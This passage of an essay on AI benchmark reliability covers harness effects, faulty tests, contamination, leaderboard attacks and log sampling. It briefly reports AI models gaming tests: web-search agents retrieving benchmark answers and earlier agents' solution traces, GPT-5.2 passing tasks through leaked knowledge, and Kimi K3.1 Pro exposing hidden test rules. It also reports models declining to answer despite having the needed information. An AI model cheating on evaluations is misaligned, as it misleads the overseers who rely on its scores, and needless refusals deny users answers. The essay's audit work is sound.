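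For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and an outside tester. On average, the outside testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' contained 0.0%. Developers may well document their tests less thoroughly, but a figure of exactly zero suggests that the way the database collected their scores also played a part.

The audit's low figure for documentation also needs caution, because it mainly reflects how many benchmarks the tool had yet to describe. The median benchmark had entries for only 10.7% of 28 fields, such as its purpose and known limitations. Much of this information comes from descriptions that a language model generates from a benchmark's documents, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had such a description. Among the benchmarks in GPT-5's record, those with a description had entries for 93% of the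 fields on average, compared with 11% for the rest.

Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of 49,865 model–benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Here too the database misses some published scores. For example, it lists OpenAI as the only source for GPT-5's results on FrontierMath, although Epoch AI runs that benchmark and publishes scores for leading models. The true share is probably lower, but unless the database is missing a great many results, most scores still have no independent check.

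Where several organisations had reported the same metric, the researchers compared the highest score with the lowest:

divergence = (highest score − lowest score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

The paper flags any divergence above 5% (5 points on a percentage scale). Of 181 groups of scores from more than one organisation, 94 (51.9%) exceeded that threshold. The paper also reports divergence in 7.2% of pairs with several reporting parties, or about 65 of 900. Both figures describe much the same disagreements. The second is lower probably because, for most of those 900 pairs, no two organisations had scored the same metric.

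Some of the gaps are large. Three organisations report scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and the scores range from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reports 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reports 61.8%. But Llama 3.2 models range from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, and the entry doesn't give a size, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

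The 5% threshold is also the same for every benchmark, however noisy. One answer on a 15-problem AIME paper changes the score by 6.7 points, so two runs that differ on one problem count as divergent. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, a 3-point gap would be very hard to explain by chance, but the tool doesn't flag it. Only six MMLU-Pro entries exceeded the threshold, although 166 models had results from at least two organisations. The 51.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a typical score would fail to reproduce, but it does show that large disagreements are common among the few scores the database can compare.

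### How much the set-up changes a score

A newsletter post from Epoch AI reports that four popular harnesses use different prompts for GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, and that their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. Epoch tried several prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model with public weights, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so those differences weren't statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much. The Evaluation Cards tool would still flag a 6-point gap.

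Agent benchmarks are more sensitive because the harness also determines which tools the agent has. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the agent software changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The interface between the harness and the model also affects scores. MiniMax reports that its model scored 23 points higher on τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one.

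Epoch found that an open model's score depended on which company hosted it. It ran five models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, four times each. Some hosts rejected requests because they had received too many. Others returned empty or incomplete answers, or set a lower limit on response length than they advertised. In one case, gpt-oss performed equally well at low, medium and high reasoning effort because the setting never reached the model. In a published total, these faults would all look like wrong answers from the model.

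Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong, which made the differences larger. For scores on its own site, it usually makes sure no such errors remain. Hosts also had more trouble with a recent model than with an established one. Epoch says bugs are common when a model comes out and disappear later, so an outside score from the first few days after release deserves extra caution.

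Most scores may still be roughly right despite these effects. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores for models released between 2023 and 2025 with its own results, and most matched closely. This is good evidence against widespread inflation on a simple multiple-choice test, but weaker evidence about agent benchmarks, where the set-up affects scores more.

Item scores can show which questions cause such differences. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) tests models under 26 configurations and publishes a 1 or a 0 for every item under each. The files also record how often the grader could find no answer, which separates wrong answers from unreadable ones. Anyone can recalculate every number in the paper in about ten seconds on an ordinary computer, without running a model.

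### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra

The largest recent effect of a harness was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
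|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A game takes many requests to the model. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, and shortens the conversation when it gets too long. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, so what the model can remember seems to matter far more than how much it reasons at each step. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

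The two headline scores come from different effort levels as well as different harnesses. The Provider Adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort.

Both harnesses are reasonable choices. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same conditions, so it is better for comparing them. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a customer would get. But ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so its higher score is harder to inspect.

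Some readers went wrong by comparing scores from different harnesses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web had made the same comparison in its own coverage. Astra is still far ahead on the same harness, but some of the apparent improvement was already available to the older model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes how keeping the reasoning and shortening long conversations had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's results. Naming the harness next to each score would have been enough to prevent the mistake, even without logs.

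### What people found by reading responses

An early case occurred on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran for models with public weights. In November 2023 it added DROP, a reading test whose answers are often numbers, and many otherwise capable models scored very low. Hugging Face and outside collaborators read the responses and found two faults. The grader split text into words at ordinary spaces but not at line breaks, so if a model wrote "10" followed by a line break, the grader joined the number to the next word and marked the answer wrong. The testing software also stopped the model at the first full stop, so an answer of 12.25 became 12.

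Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard the following month. The totals had looked odd, but they would have looked the same if the models had simply been bad at the test. Outsiders could also look for the cause because Hugging Face had published the leaderboard models' responses.

The responses revealed a different kind of problem in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta advertised a very high rating for Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The rating was for an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, but many readers missed it.

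The site's operators then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, with the prompts, both answers and the votes. Readers needed those answers to see that voters often preferred the experimental model's long, chatty responses full of emojis. The downloadable version ranked far lower when the Arena tested it. The original rating was an accurate count of votes for a different model, which readers could have learned from Meta's small print but not from the rating.

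### Errors in SWE-bench and FrontierMath

A faulty test can fail a correct response. OpenAI began to suspect that this was happening in SWE-bench Verified when the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The totals couldn't show whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company found out which it was.

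It ran its o3 model 64 times on each of the 500 tasks and picked out the 138 that the model did not consistently solve. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one separately, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on details of one particular solution. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentions.
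- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for things outside the description. One task came from a set of changes that fixed three bugs, but its description covered only one of them.
- The other seven had various other faults.

The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI reviewed, which were those that o3 often failed, though people sometimes apply it to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, only slightly above the record at the time. Some models did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the task description doesn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the later software version that introduced that setting.

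The tasks and tests were public, so outsiders could have found the faulty tests if they could have paid enough engineers. Three experts had reviewed every task before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 and had missed these faults. Outsiders usually can't read the full reasoning of OpenAI's models, so only the company had that evidence.

OpenAI has an interest in the result because an error in the test excuses a failure by its model, but readers can check its examples against the public code. OpenAI also audited only tasks that o3 often failed, which left out tests that were too easy to pass, a problem METR's maintainers had found in the same benchmark.

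SWE-bench Pro was designed to improve on the earlier benchmark, and OpenAI recommended it as a replacement before auditing it too. According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI found serious faults in about 30% of the 731 public tasks, or around 220, again including tests that were too strict.

FrontierMath, the collection of very hard mathematics problems, had even more errors. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version at 43% for Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% for Tier 4, the hardest group, and in 2026 it released a corrected version. Some models have scores only on the old one. To use those in its Capabilities Index, Epoch divides them by the share of problems without known errors:

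adjusted score = original score / (1 − error rate)

An original score of 40% on Tiers 1 to 3 is divided by 0.57 to give an adjusted score of about 70%. This adjustment assumes that models get no points on faulty problems. If a model got some, perhaps because a mistake in the wording didn't affect the answer, the adjusted score is too high.

Because most of the problems are private, only people with access to them could find the errors. Readers might eventually have suspected errors from the totals if model after model had stalled just below 60%. Until then, a reader who saw a score of 40% had no reason to doubt that the model had failed the other 60% of the problems.

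### Finding suspect items from their scores

Six engineers can't read every task in every benchmark, but item scores can suggest where to start. Educational testers have long used two statistics for this. The difficulty index of an item is its average score across all the models, as a share of the maximum. Despite the name, a higher value means an easier item. Discrimination measures whether the models that do well on the rest of the test also tend to do well on this item:

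discrimination = correlation between the item's score and the total score on all other items

Suppose the correct answer to a question with four options is B, but the answer key lists C. Strong models choose B and score 0. Weak models guess, so about a quarter of them choose C and score 1. The weaker models do better on this item, so its discrimination is negative. A sound item has positive discrimination because stronger models do better on it.

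In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, Jiang and colleagues calculated both statistics with results from OpenEval, their archive of 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. They looked at 567 MMLU questions, using 66 models from before November 2023, and 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, using 72 models from after June 2024.

One MMLU question had a discrimination of 0.84, so it separated strong models from weak ones very well. Two others had a discrimination around zero or below, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on these. On 144 of the 567 questions, fewer than 20% of the models were right, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The average discrimination of those 144 was −0.02, so the stronger models had no advantage. Such a question may have a wrong answer key or an unusually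 tempting wrong option, or it may have been too hard for models of that period. To find out which, someone has to read the question and some of the responses.

MMLU-Pro's items had higher average discrimination than MMLU's at every level of difficulty, and the difference was statistically significant at three of the five levels. Different models were tested on each benchmark, though, so the questions may not be the only reason for the difference. MMLU-Pro was also getting too easy. At least 80% of the newer models solved each of 373 questions out of 1,000. Every model got the same score on another 22, so dropping those would not change the order of the 72 models.

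Jiang and colleagues checked whether the results depended on any one developer by removing each of 17 developers' models in turn from a larger group of 122 models. The statistics for the items barely changed. But models from different developers often learn from similar data, so they may share mistakes. If most of the strong models have learned the same wrong fact, a good question about it will look faulty.

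The calculation requires scores from many models on the same items. A company that publishes item scores for only three of its own models gives outsiders too little data, unless they can add results from elsewhere. Discrimination can also miss a faulty item. If the strong models have memorised a wrong answer key, they will get the point and the weak ones won't, so the item will appear to discriminate well.

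## Why raw responses are withheld

People found most of the errors described in the previous section by reading items and responses, so publishers need good reasons to withhold them. The most familiar reason is contamination. According to *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, 60% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 is based on private test sets or held-out answers.

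### How responses give away the test

Published responses can reveal private questions. On item 137 of the invented benchmark, the model wrote that the adults pay 36 euros and the children 27, so the family pays 63. Someone who had never seen the question could reconstruct most of it from that sentence. If the release also marks each response right or wrong, every response marked right reveals an answer.

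Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested models on GPQA Diamond, whose questions are available only on request. His records stored a code calculated from each prompt instead of the prompt itself, but the models had restated questions in their reasoning. Before publishing the records, he searched them for word sequences from the questions and found 5,669 matches in 198 files. He put the responses behind the same kind of access request as GPQA and openly published data without question text, from which anyone can reproduce every number in his paper. Automatic redaction might not have been enough, since a search for exact word sequences misses paraphrased questions.

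Published logs can also spoil a test without entering any training data. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web and found that some retrieved benchmark answers during the test. Some agents found solution traces left by earlier agents. The researchers detected this by using a program to flag suspicious searches and page requests in the agents' logs, then a judge model to check whether the returned content closely matched the question.

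Public items do end up in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a new question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions and answers from the same test, none of which were in the prompt. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a public set of programming problems, and in one case copied a typo from the original. It also reproduced 35% of GPQA-Main, the larger set from which GPQA Diamond comes.

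When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. The adjustment is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced only 9% of HumanEval and none of GPQA-Main, so heavy contamination isn't inevitable even when a test has been public for years.

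### What secrecy protects

Publishers can protect a live test without withholding everything else. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in several languages, keeps its test sentences and scoring material private but publishes its method, results and some separate examples. *NitiBench+* publishes 498 cases with the court's reasoning and the grading instructions, ranks models on another 500, and keeps 672 in reserve.

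*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) announces a fuller release that will include all the public items, every model reply and every grade. The researchers will withhold only a private set, which they will use to detect contamination. Releasing this much is easier for them than for most benchmark makers because they can generate new problems from new random seeds, whereas a legal benchmark needs more court cases. Like the makers of NitiBench+, they will put a canary string, a distinctive piece of text, in every released file so that developers can filter the file out of their training data. The string works only if developers look for it and people who copy the questions copy it too.

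Private questions are also often visible to the companies being tested, because an evaluator usually has to send a company the questions to test its model. Some providers offer terms that forbid them from keeping the questions or training on them, and M-GATE's makers use those terms where they can, but other providers don't offer them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the benchmark's questions, owns them, and can see the questions and solutions for all but 50. Withholding responses from the public may keep the questions OpenAI can see away from rival developers, but not from OpenAI itself.

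### Whether openness helps against contamination

Jiang and colleagues, in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, reply that openness can help fight contamination. Developers can more easily filter test items out of their training data if they know what the items are, and outsiders can investigate a suspicious score by examining the items and responses. They also say their proposal allows publishers to hold some items back, restrict access to registered researchers, or release the data after an embargo of, for example, one evaluation cycle.

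*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* partly supports this. Its researchers could recognise the copied questions because they had the test sets. But ordinary published responses stop at the answer, so they would not have shown the copying. The researchers had to run the models themselves with the usual stopping rules switched off.

Logs were more useful for agents. One Terminal-Bench task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers prompted Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check but that aren't in the instructions. In ordinary attempts, a judge model found signs of such hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the previous version.

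A small private benchmark is harder to reconcile with openness. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) publishes ten problems with solutions and keeps about 50 private. Its makers already follow the advice to hold items back, and Jiang and colleagues suggest comparing scores on public and private items to look for contamination. With so few problems, though, the comparison can detect only a huge effect. If a model would solve half of each set without any contamination, the standard error of the difference is:

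√(0.25/10 + 0.25/50) = 17 points

Memorisation would have to raise the public score by about 34 points for the gap to be statistically significant, and the two sets would have to be equally difficult. Publishing another 20 problems would cut the standard error to 13 points, but it would leave only 30 problems for the live test and make that test's score less precise.

An embargo would eventually use up the private problems. Physicists would have to write 50 new ones after each release, and new scores might not be comparable with old ones. NitiBench+ has enough cases in reserve to replace its live test once. Restricted access would let more people check the physics, but ERNIE reproduced a third of GPQA-Main even though users had to request access to it, perhaps because someone had posted a copy elsewhere.

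For a benchmark like TPBench, the reply is therefore a good argument for publishing a 0 or 1 for each model on each numbered problem, which would reveal no physics, but not for publishing the live problems or the responses to them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how well their safeguards work in practice.

### How totals can reveal hidden answers

Even totals can reveal a test's answers if competitors can submit many times. Suppose a company publishes 500 yes-or-no questions and keeps the answers secret. A competitor answers "yes" to everything and scores 52%. It then changes the first answer to "no". If the score rises to 52.2%, the right answer is "no", and if it drops to 51.8%, it is "yes". After about 500 submissions, the competitor knows every answer without building a model. If the company also published item scores, one submission would be enough, because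 the items scored 0 would be the ones whose answer is "no".

Rounding the totals makes this trick harder, but Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe another that still works:

1. Submit many random answer sheets.
2. Keep the sheets that score at least 50%.
3. Answer each question the way most of the kept sheets do.

Each kept sheet is right slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With k submissions and n hidden answers, the gain over 50% grows roughly as √(k/n). A competitor who submitted 1,000 random sheets could expect a final score of about 79% on a test with 500 questions and about 61% on one with 4,000.

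The competitor has learned nothing about the subject. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 hidden answers, using 4,000 for the public leaderboard and the rest for a final ranking. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, splits its tests the same way. The attack raised the public score well above chance, while the score on the other 8,000 answers stayed close to 50%.

Their defence, the Ladder, limits what each submission can reveal. The host reports a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by more than a fixed margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the host repeats the previous best. With a margin of 2 points, a team's reported score can improve at most about 50 times between 0% and 100%, however often the team submits. Random sheets also become less useful as the best score rises, because fewer of them beat it.

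Blum and Hardt proved that, for k submissions scored on n answers, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), while an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow as √(k/n). With 4,000 answers, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's expression by ten and the Ladder's by only 1.1. Because a good margin is hard to choose in advance, they also designed a version that sets its own. It reports a new score only if the improvement over the previous best is larger than one standard error of the paired difference, which the host can calculate from the item scores.

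They then applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. A few of the top ten entries changed places, but none moved more than two ranks. Competitors had hardly overfitted to the public leaderboard in that contest, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest teams. The proof and the simulated attack provide the evidence that it stops cheats.

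Competitors can weaken the defence by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden answers needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improves the defence by adding randomness. Making the test 1,000 times as large now reduces the error bound to about a sixteenth of its former value, compared with a tenth before the change.

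ARC-AGI-1, an earlier version of ARC Prize's puzzle benchmark, used the same 100 private tasks in four competitions, and *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) estimates that participants received around 10,000 scores. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) warns that teams could infer features of the hidden tasks by watching which changes to their programs raised the score, though this doesn't prove that any team benefited. An ARC answer is a grid of colours, so random guesses reveal far less than they do on yes-or-no questions. For the next version, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists 120 tasks for scores during the competition and another 120 for the final result.

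Leaderboards like NitiBench+'s are less exposed because the organisers run each model themselves, so nobody can submit handmade answers. Blum and Hardt also note that developers who use a test only to check whether a new version clearly beats their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder. But a company that tests dozens of versions and announces the highest score is still partly selecting for luck.

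### Dangerous, private and commercially sensitive responses

Some responses would be harmful to publish even if no model ever trained on them. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 includes a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions", and correct responses to some of them could give a reader specific steps for turning a biological agent into a weapon. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares such reports with a reporting standard called STREAM, objects that readers can't tell what kinds of task the set contains. It recommends publishing one example question with a sample answer, and Anthropic could choose one that is safe to print. Anthropic could also publish an unlabelled score of zero or one for each of the 33 questions, which wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

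In cyber evaluations, the danger comes mostly from responses that succeed. The UK AI Security Institute kept its hacking puzzles private and didn't name the models it tested. In its study of their logs, it could still count refusals and quote one, because an apology repeated hundreds of times doesn't help an attacker. Without the models' names, however, readers can't tell which products the results apply to.

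Privacy matters most when a test uses real conversations, as some of OpenAI's do. Removing names may not be enough, because a person's illness, employer and town can together identify them. The model's reply may repeat those details, so it must stay private too. The publisher can still release the number of conversations, the grades and the severity of each failure, as long as no group is small enough to point to one person. It can also invent similar conversations to show how the grader works. Burnell and colleagues note that psychology and medicine have made progress on sharing results despite considerable privacy problems.

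Companies may want to withhold more raw responses than trade secrecy justifies. METR (2026) protects outputs from private models, and any outputs that include hidden reasoning, more strictly than other outputs from public models. Its strictest level covers information such as model architecture, training processes and release dates. Less protection for public models' outputs is reasonable because anyone can already get final answers from those models.

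The risk that a rival might train its own model on published responses also depends on whether they include hidden reasoning. If a model is public, a rival can ask it far more questions than any benchmark contains, so publishing 500 of its answers adds very little. Publishing its hidden reasoning could help a rival more, because a rival can't buy access to that reasoning and it may show how the model solves hard problems.

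### Cost and embarrassment

Burnell and colleagues report that researchers have had few incentives to clean, document and maintain item-level results. Jiang and colleagues reply that the responses already exist once the test is over, so nobody has to run the models again. But someone still has to convert and check the files, and a shared archive, especially one as large as HELM's, needs lasting funds for storage and corrections. Cost is a better excuse for withholding long agent logs than item scores. For example, a 0 or 1 for each of AILuminate's 12,000 prompts on each of its 15 listed systems would fit in a file of less than a megabyte.

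Researchers also fear that others will find flaws in their systems or use the data to publish a discovery first. Fear of exposure is no reason to withhold responses, because finding flaws is one of the main reasons to publish them. The risk of being beaten to a discovery can justify a short delay, especially for a small team that spent a long time collecting the data. Burnell and colleagues suggest giving each set of results a citable identifier so that its creators get credit.

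### Which reasons justify publishing only totals

| Reason | What it justifies withholding | Whether a delay is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | live items and responses that reveal them | yes, if the publisher can replace the items |
| Competitors guessing hidden answers | item scores and most intermediate totals | yes, until the competition ends and its items are retired |
| Dangerous content | items and responses that would help an attacker | sometimes in cybersecurity, rarely in biology |
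| Privacy | conversations and replies that could identify someone | no |
| Trade secrets | outputs of unreleased models, hidden reasoning | often for outputs, less often for reasoning |
| Cost | the bulkiest logs | yes, while someone prepares the files |
| Fear of being beaten to a discovery | data for a planned paper | yes, for a short time |
| Fear of exposure | nothing | no delay is justified |

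Delaying publication helps in cybersecurity when a response exploits a fault that software makers can fix in the meantime. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous don't become obsolete in the same way.

The only strong reason to publish nothing but totals is that a competition has hidden answers and allows repeated submissions, which is also a reason to publish fewer totals. In most other cases, the publisher can release the score for each item without the text.

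## Ways to release more than totals

A table of item scores is the simplest of several forms of release between totals and full logs. Other forms reveal only some of the text, delay its release, or limit who can see it. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), for example, AI companies give a regulator random samples of their models' responses. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians published *First Proof*, ten questions from their own research for AI systems to attempt. They encrypted the answers and released them about a week later.

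| Form of release | What an outsider can check | What remains hidden | A real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item scores without text | whether one model's lead is significant, which items look faulty | whether any score is deserved | METR's scores on its private tasks |
| Random sample of responses | roughly how often the grading is wrong | rare faults | company reports under the EU Code |
| Public subset beside a private one | what the items look like and how the grader treats them | whether the private items are equally good | TPBench's ten published physics problems |
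| Release after an embargo | everything, but late | the text while the test is in use | the answers to *First Proof* |
| Encrypted or access-controlled logs | everything, for people who get access | the text, for everyone else | Bahuguna's GPQA Diamond responses |
| Outside reviewer with full access | the reviewer's findings and reasons | most of the evidence | METR's work at Anthropic, the nearest case so far |
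| Cryptographic commitment before publication | whether the publisher has changed a file since | whether the file was honest to begin with | the encrypted answers to *First Proof* |

Item scores are easy to publish, but they don't show why a model failed. Kapoor and colleagues released the logs of all their agent runs, which contain about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. One of the benchmarks they used, AssistantBench, includes an instruction not to guess. The logs showed that some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, found the information they needed but declined to answer because they weren't sure it was enough. Item scores would have recorded these cases only as failures. The runs cost about $40,000, so without the logs, outsiders would have had to spend a lot to see the same behaviour.

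A public subset is useful only if it resembles the private items. If the publisher picks the public items after seeing the results, it can pick those that the grader handled well. The publisher can avoid this by drawing the public items at random from the full set before testing any model.

Encryption gives limited protection if the publisher prints the password next to the file. Programs that collect training data will probably not read the contents, but a person who wants to cheat can. If only registered researchers get the password, the test is safer, but fewer people can look for errors.

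Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that developers want to protect their systems while evaluators want to protect their hidden test sets. They call the challenge of protecting both "mutual privacy". Giving one side full access may therefore require the other to reveal a secret.

### How much a random sample shows

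Suppose an outsider draws n logs at random, reads them and finds no faults, such as a right answer that the grader marked wrong. The 95% upper bound on the share of faulty logs comes from the same formula as the bound for an agent that never misbehaves in testing:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Logs read, none faulty | Upper bound on the fault rate | Chance of finding at least one fault if 10% of logs are faulty |
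|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 41% |
| 20 | 14% | 88% |
| 59 | 5% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 1% | over 99.9% |

A random sample of five logs is enough to detect very common faults, but not rarer ones. If half of all logs are faulty, the chance of finding at least one faulty log among five is 97%. If 10% are faulty, a reader of five logs will more often than not find none. To show with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 5%, a reader must check at least 59 logs and find no faults. If one of the 59 is faulty, the upper bound on the fault rate rises to about 8%, and if three are, it rises to about 13%.

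The size of a benchmark hardly affects how many logs need checking. If someone checks 59 random logs out of 500 and finds them all clean, at most 23 of the 500 (4.6%) are likely to be faulty. If the 59 come from a million logs, the bound is 5%. A useful check therefore doesn't require reading every log, even when a publisher has a large number of them.

The bound covers only faults that the reader can recognise. A physicist may notice a wrong answer key that a general reader would miss, and nobody can tell that an answer was memorised if the response looks like ordinary work.

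### Why the publisher must not choose the sample

These figures assume that every log had the same chance of selection. Suppose 100 of a publisher's 500 logs are faulty. A random draw of 59 would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of including no faulty logs. But a publisher that knows which logs are faulty can choose 59 of the other 400, and the reader would then calculate an upper bound of 5% when the true rate is 20%.

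A publisher that promises a random draw can still repeat it until it likes the result. At a fault rate of 20%, five random logs are all clean 33% of the time, so a publisher would need three draws on average to get a clean set. An employee may even redraw in good faith, believing that a confusing log in the first draw would give readers the wrong impression.

The publisher should therefore fix the set of logs first, and somebody else should then choose which ones to read. A cryptographic commitment makes this possible while the logs are still secret:

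1. The publisher numbers the logs and adds a long random string to each.
2. It calculates a digest of each log with its string, and publishes the digests.
3. The reader picks numbers at random.
4. The publisher hands over those logs and their strings, and the reader recalculates the digests.

Changing a single character in a log would change its digest, so the publisher can't replace a log after learning which ones the reader wants. Without the random strings, an outsider could work out a short response by calculating the digests of likely responses, such as "Answer: 63", until one matched. If a digest doesn't match, or the publisher can't produce the log, the reader should count that log as faulty.

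The reader can also cheat by picking logs with bad scores. Both sides can prevent this by agreeing in advance to select logs using random numbers generated from a public source, such as the next national lottery draw.

A commitment can't show that the logs were genuine when the publisher committed to them. The publisher might also have run the test ten times and committed only to the best run. Rerunning some of the sampled items on the same model might expose invented logs, but readers usually have to trust the publisher about how many runs it made.

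### What the EU Code requires

The Code's voluntary Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models, which could create large-scale risks such as helping people make biological weapons. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released it to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act.

A company that signs the Code sends a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office when it releases a model. The report must give all the evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks and explain how the company ran and scored the tests. For each relevant evaluation, it must also include "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs". For an agent, a sample can be the record of everything it did on a task.

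The company must also include any record that matters for understanding a risk, even if it wasn't among the five drawn at random. A sample that small will probably miss a single log of a rare but dangerous failure.

If five samples show no faults, the fault rate could still be as high as 45%. Five samples are enough for the AI Office to see what a test looks like and perhaps notice a gross error, but not to check a score. The Office can ask for more random samples, and 59 would be reasonable. The Code's clause on samples doesn't specify who draws them or how anyone can check the draw. The Office could fix this by asking for a numbered list of logs and choosing the numbers itself.

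The samples may also arrive after the model is on the market. If the AI Office believes that a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late. Meanwhile it has to send an interim report justifying the release, but the interim report doesn't need to contain samples.

The public gets much less than the regulator. The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The company publishes only a summary that describes the results at a high level, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. It has to publish the summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

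When a company discloses responses to a regulator such as the AI Office instead of publishing them, the regulator can read dangerous or private text that nobody should post online, and it can ask the company for more. But outside researchers can't compare the samples with their own results or tell whether anyone at the AI Office has read the samples. The Office could publish how many logs it read, how it chose them and how many faults it found without revealing any benchmark items.

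### Other reporting standards

Other standards give the publisher more choice. The request that Anthropic publish one example question with a sample answer is based on STREAM, a standard for chemical and biological tests in model reports. An example helps readers understand the task, but the publisher chooses it, so it isn't evidence of how often the grading is wrong.

Evaluators who follow the international guidance based on the US draft NIST AI 800-2 keep full logs, so they would at least have the logs available if an outsider asked for a sample.

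Every Eval Ever, the shared file format, has a place for item-level results but also accepts records with only an aggregate score. A common format makes item scores much easier to combine once people publish them, and the people who run an archive or leaderboard could require them with every entry.

### What embedded evaluators can publish

Companies can also let outsiders read secret material on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety information because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and conclusions, a practice people in the industry call embedded evaluation. Readers without this access still depend on what the evaluators are free to write.

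In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But in October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Both reportedly still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, though by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

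Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all its discussions. It said that returning evaluators control their methods and conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

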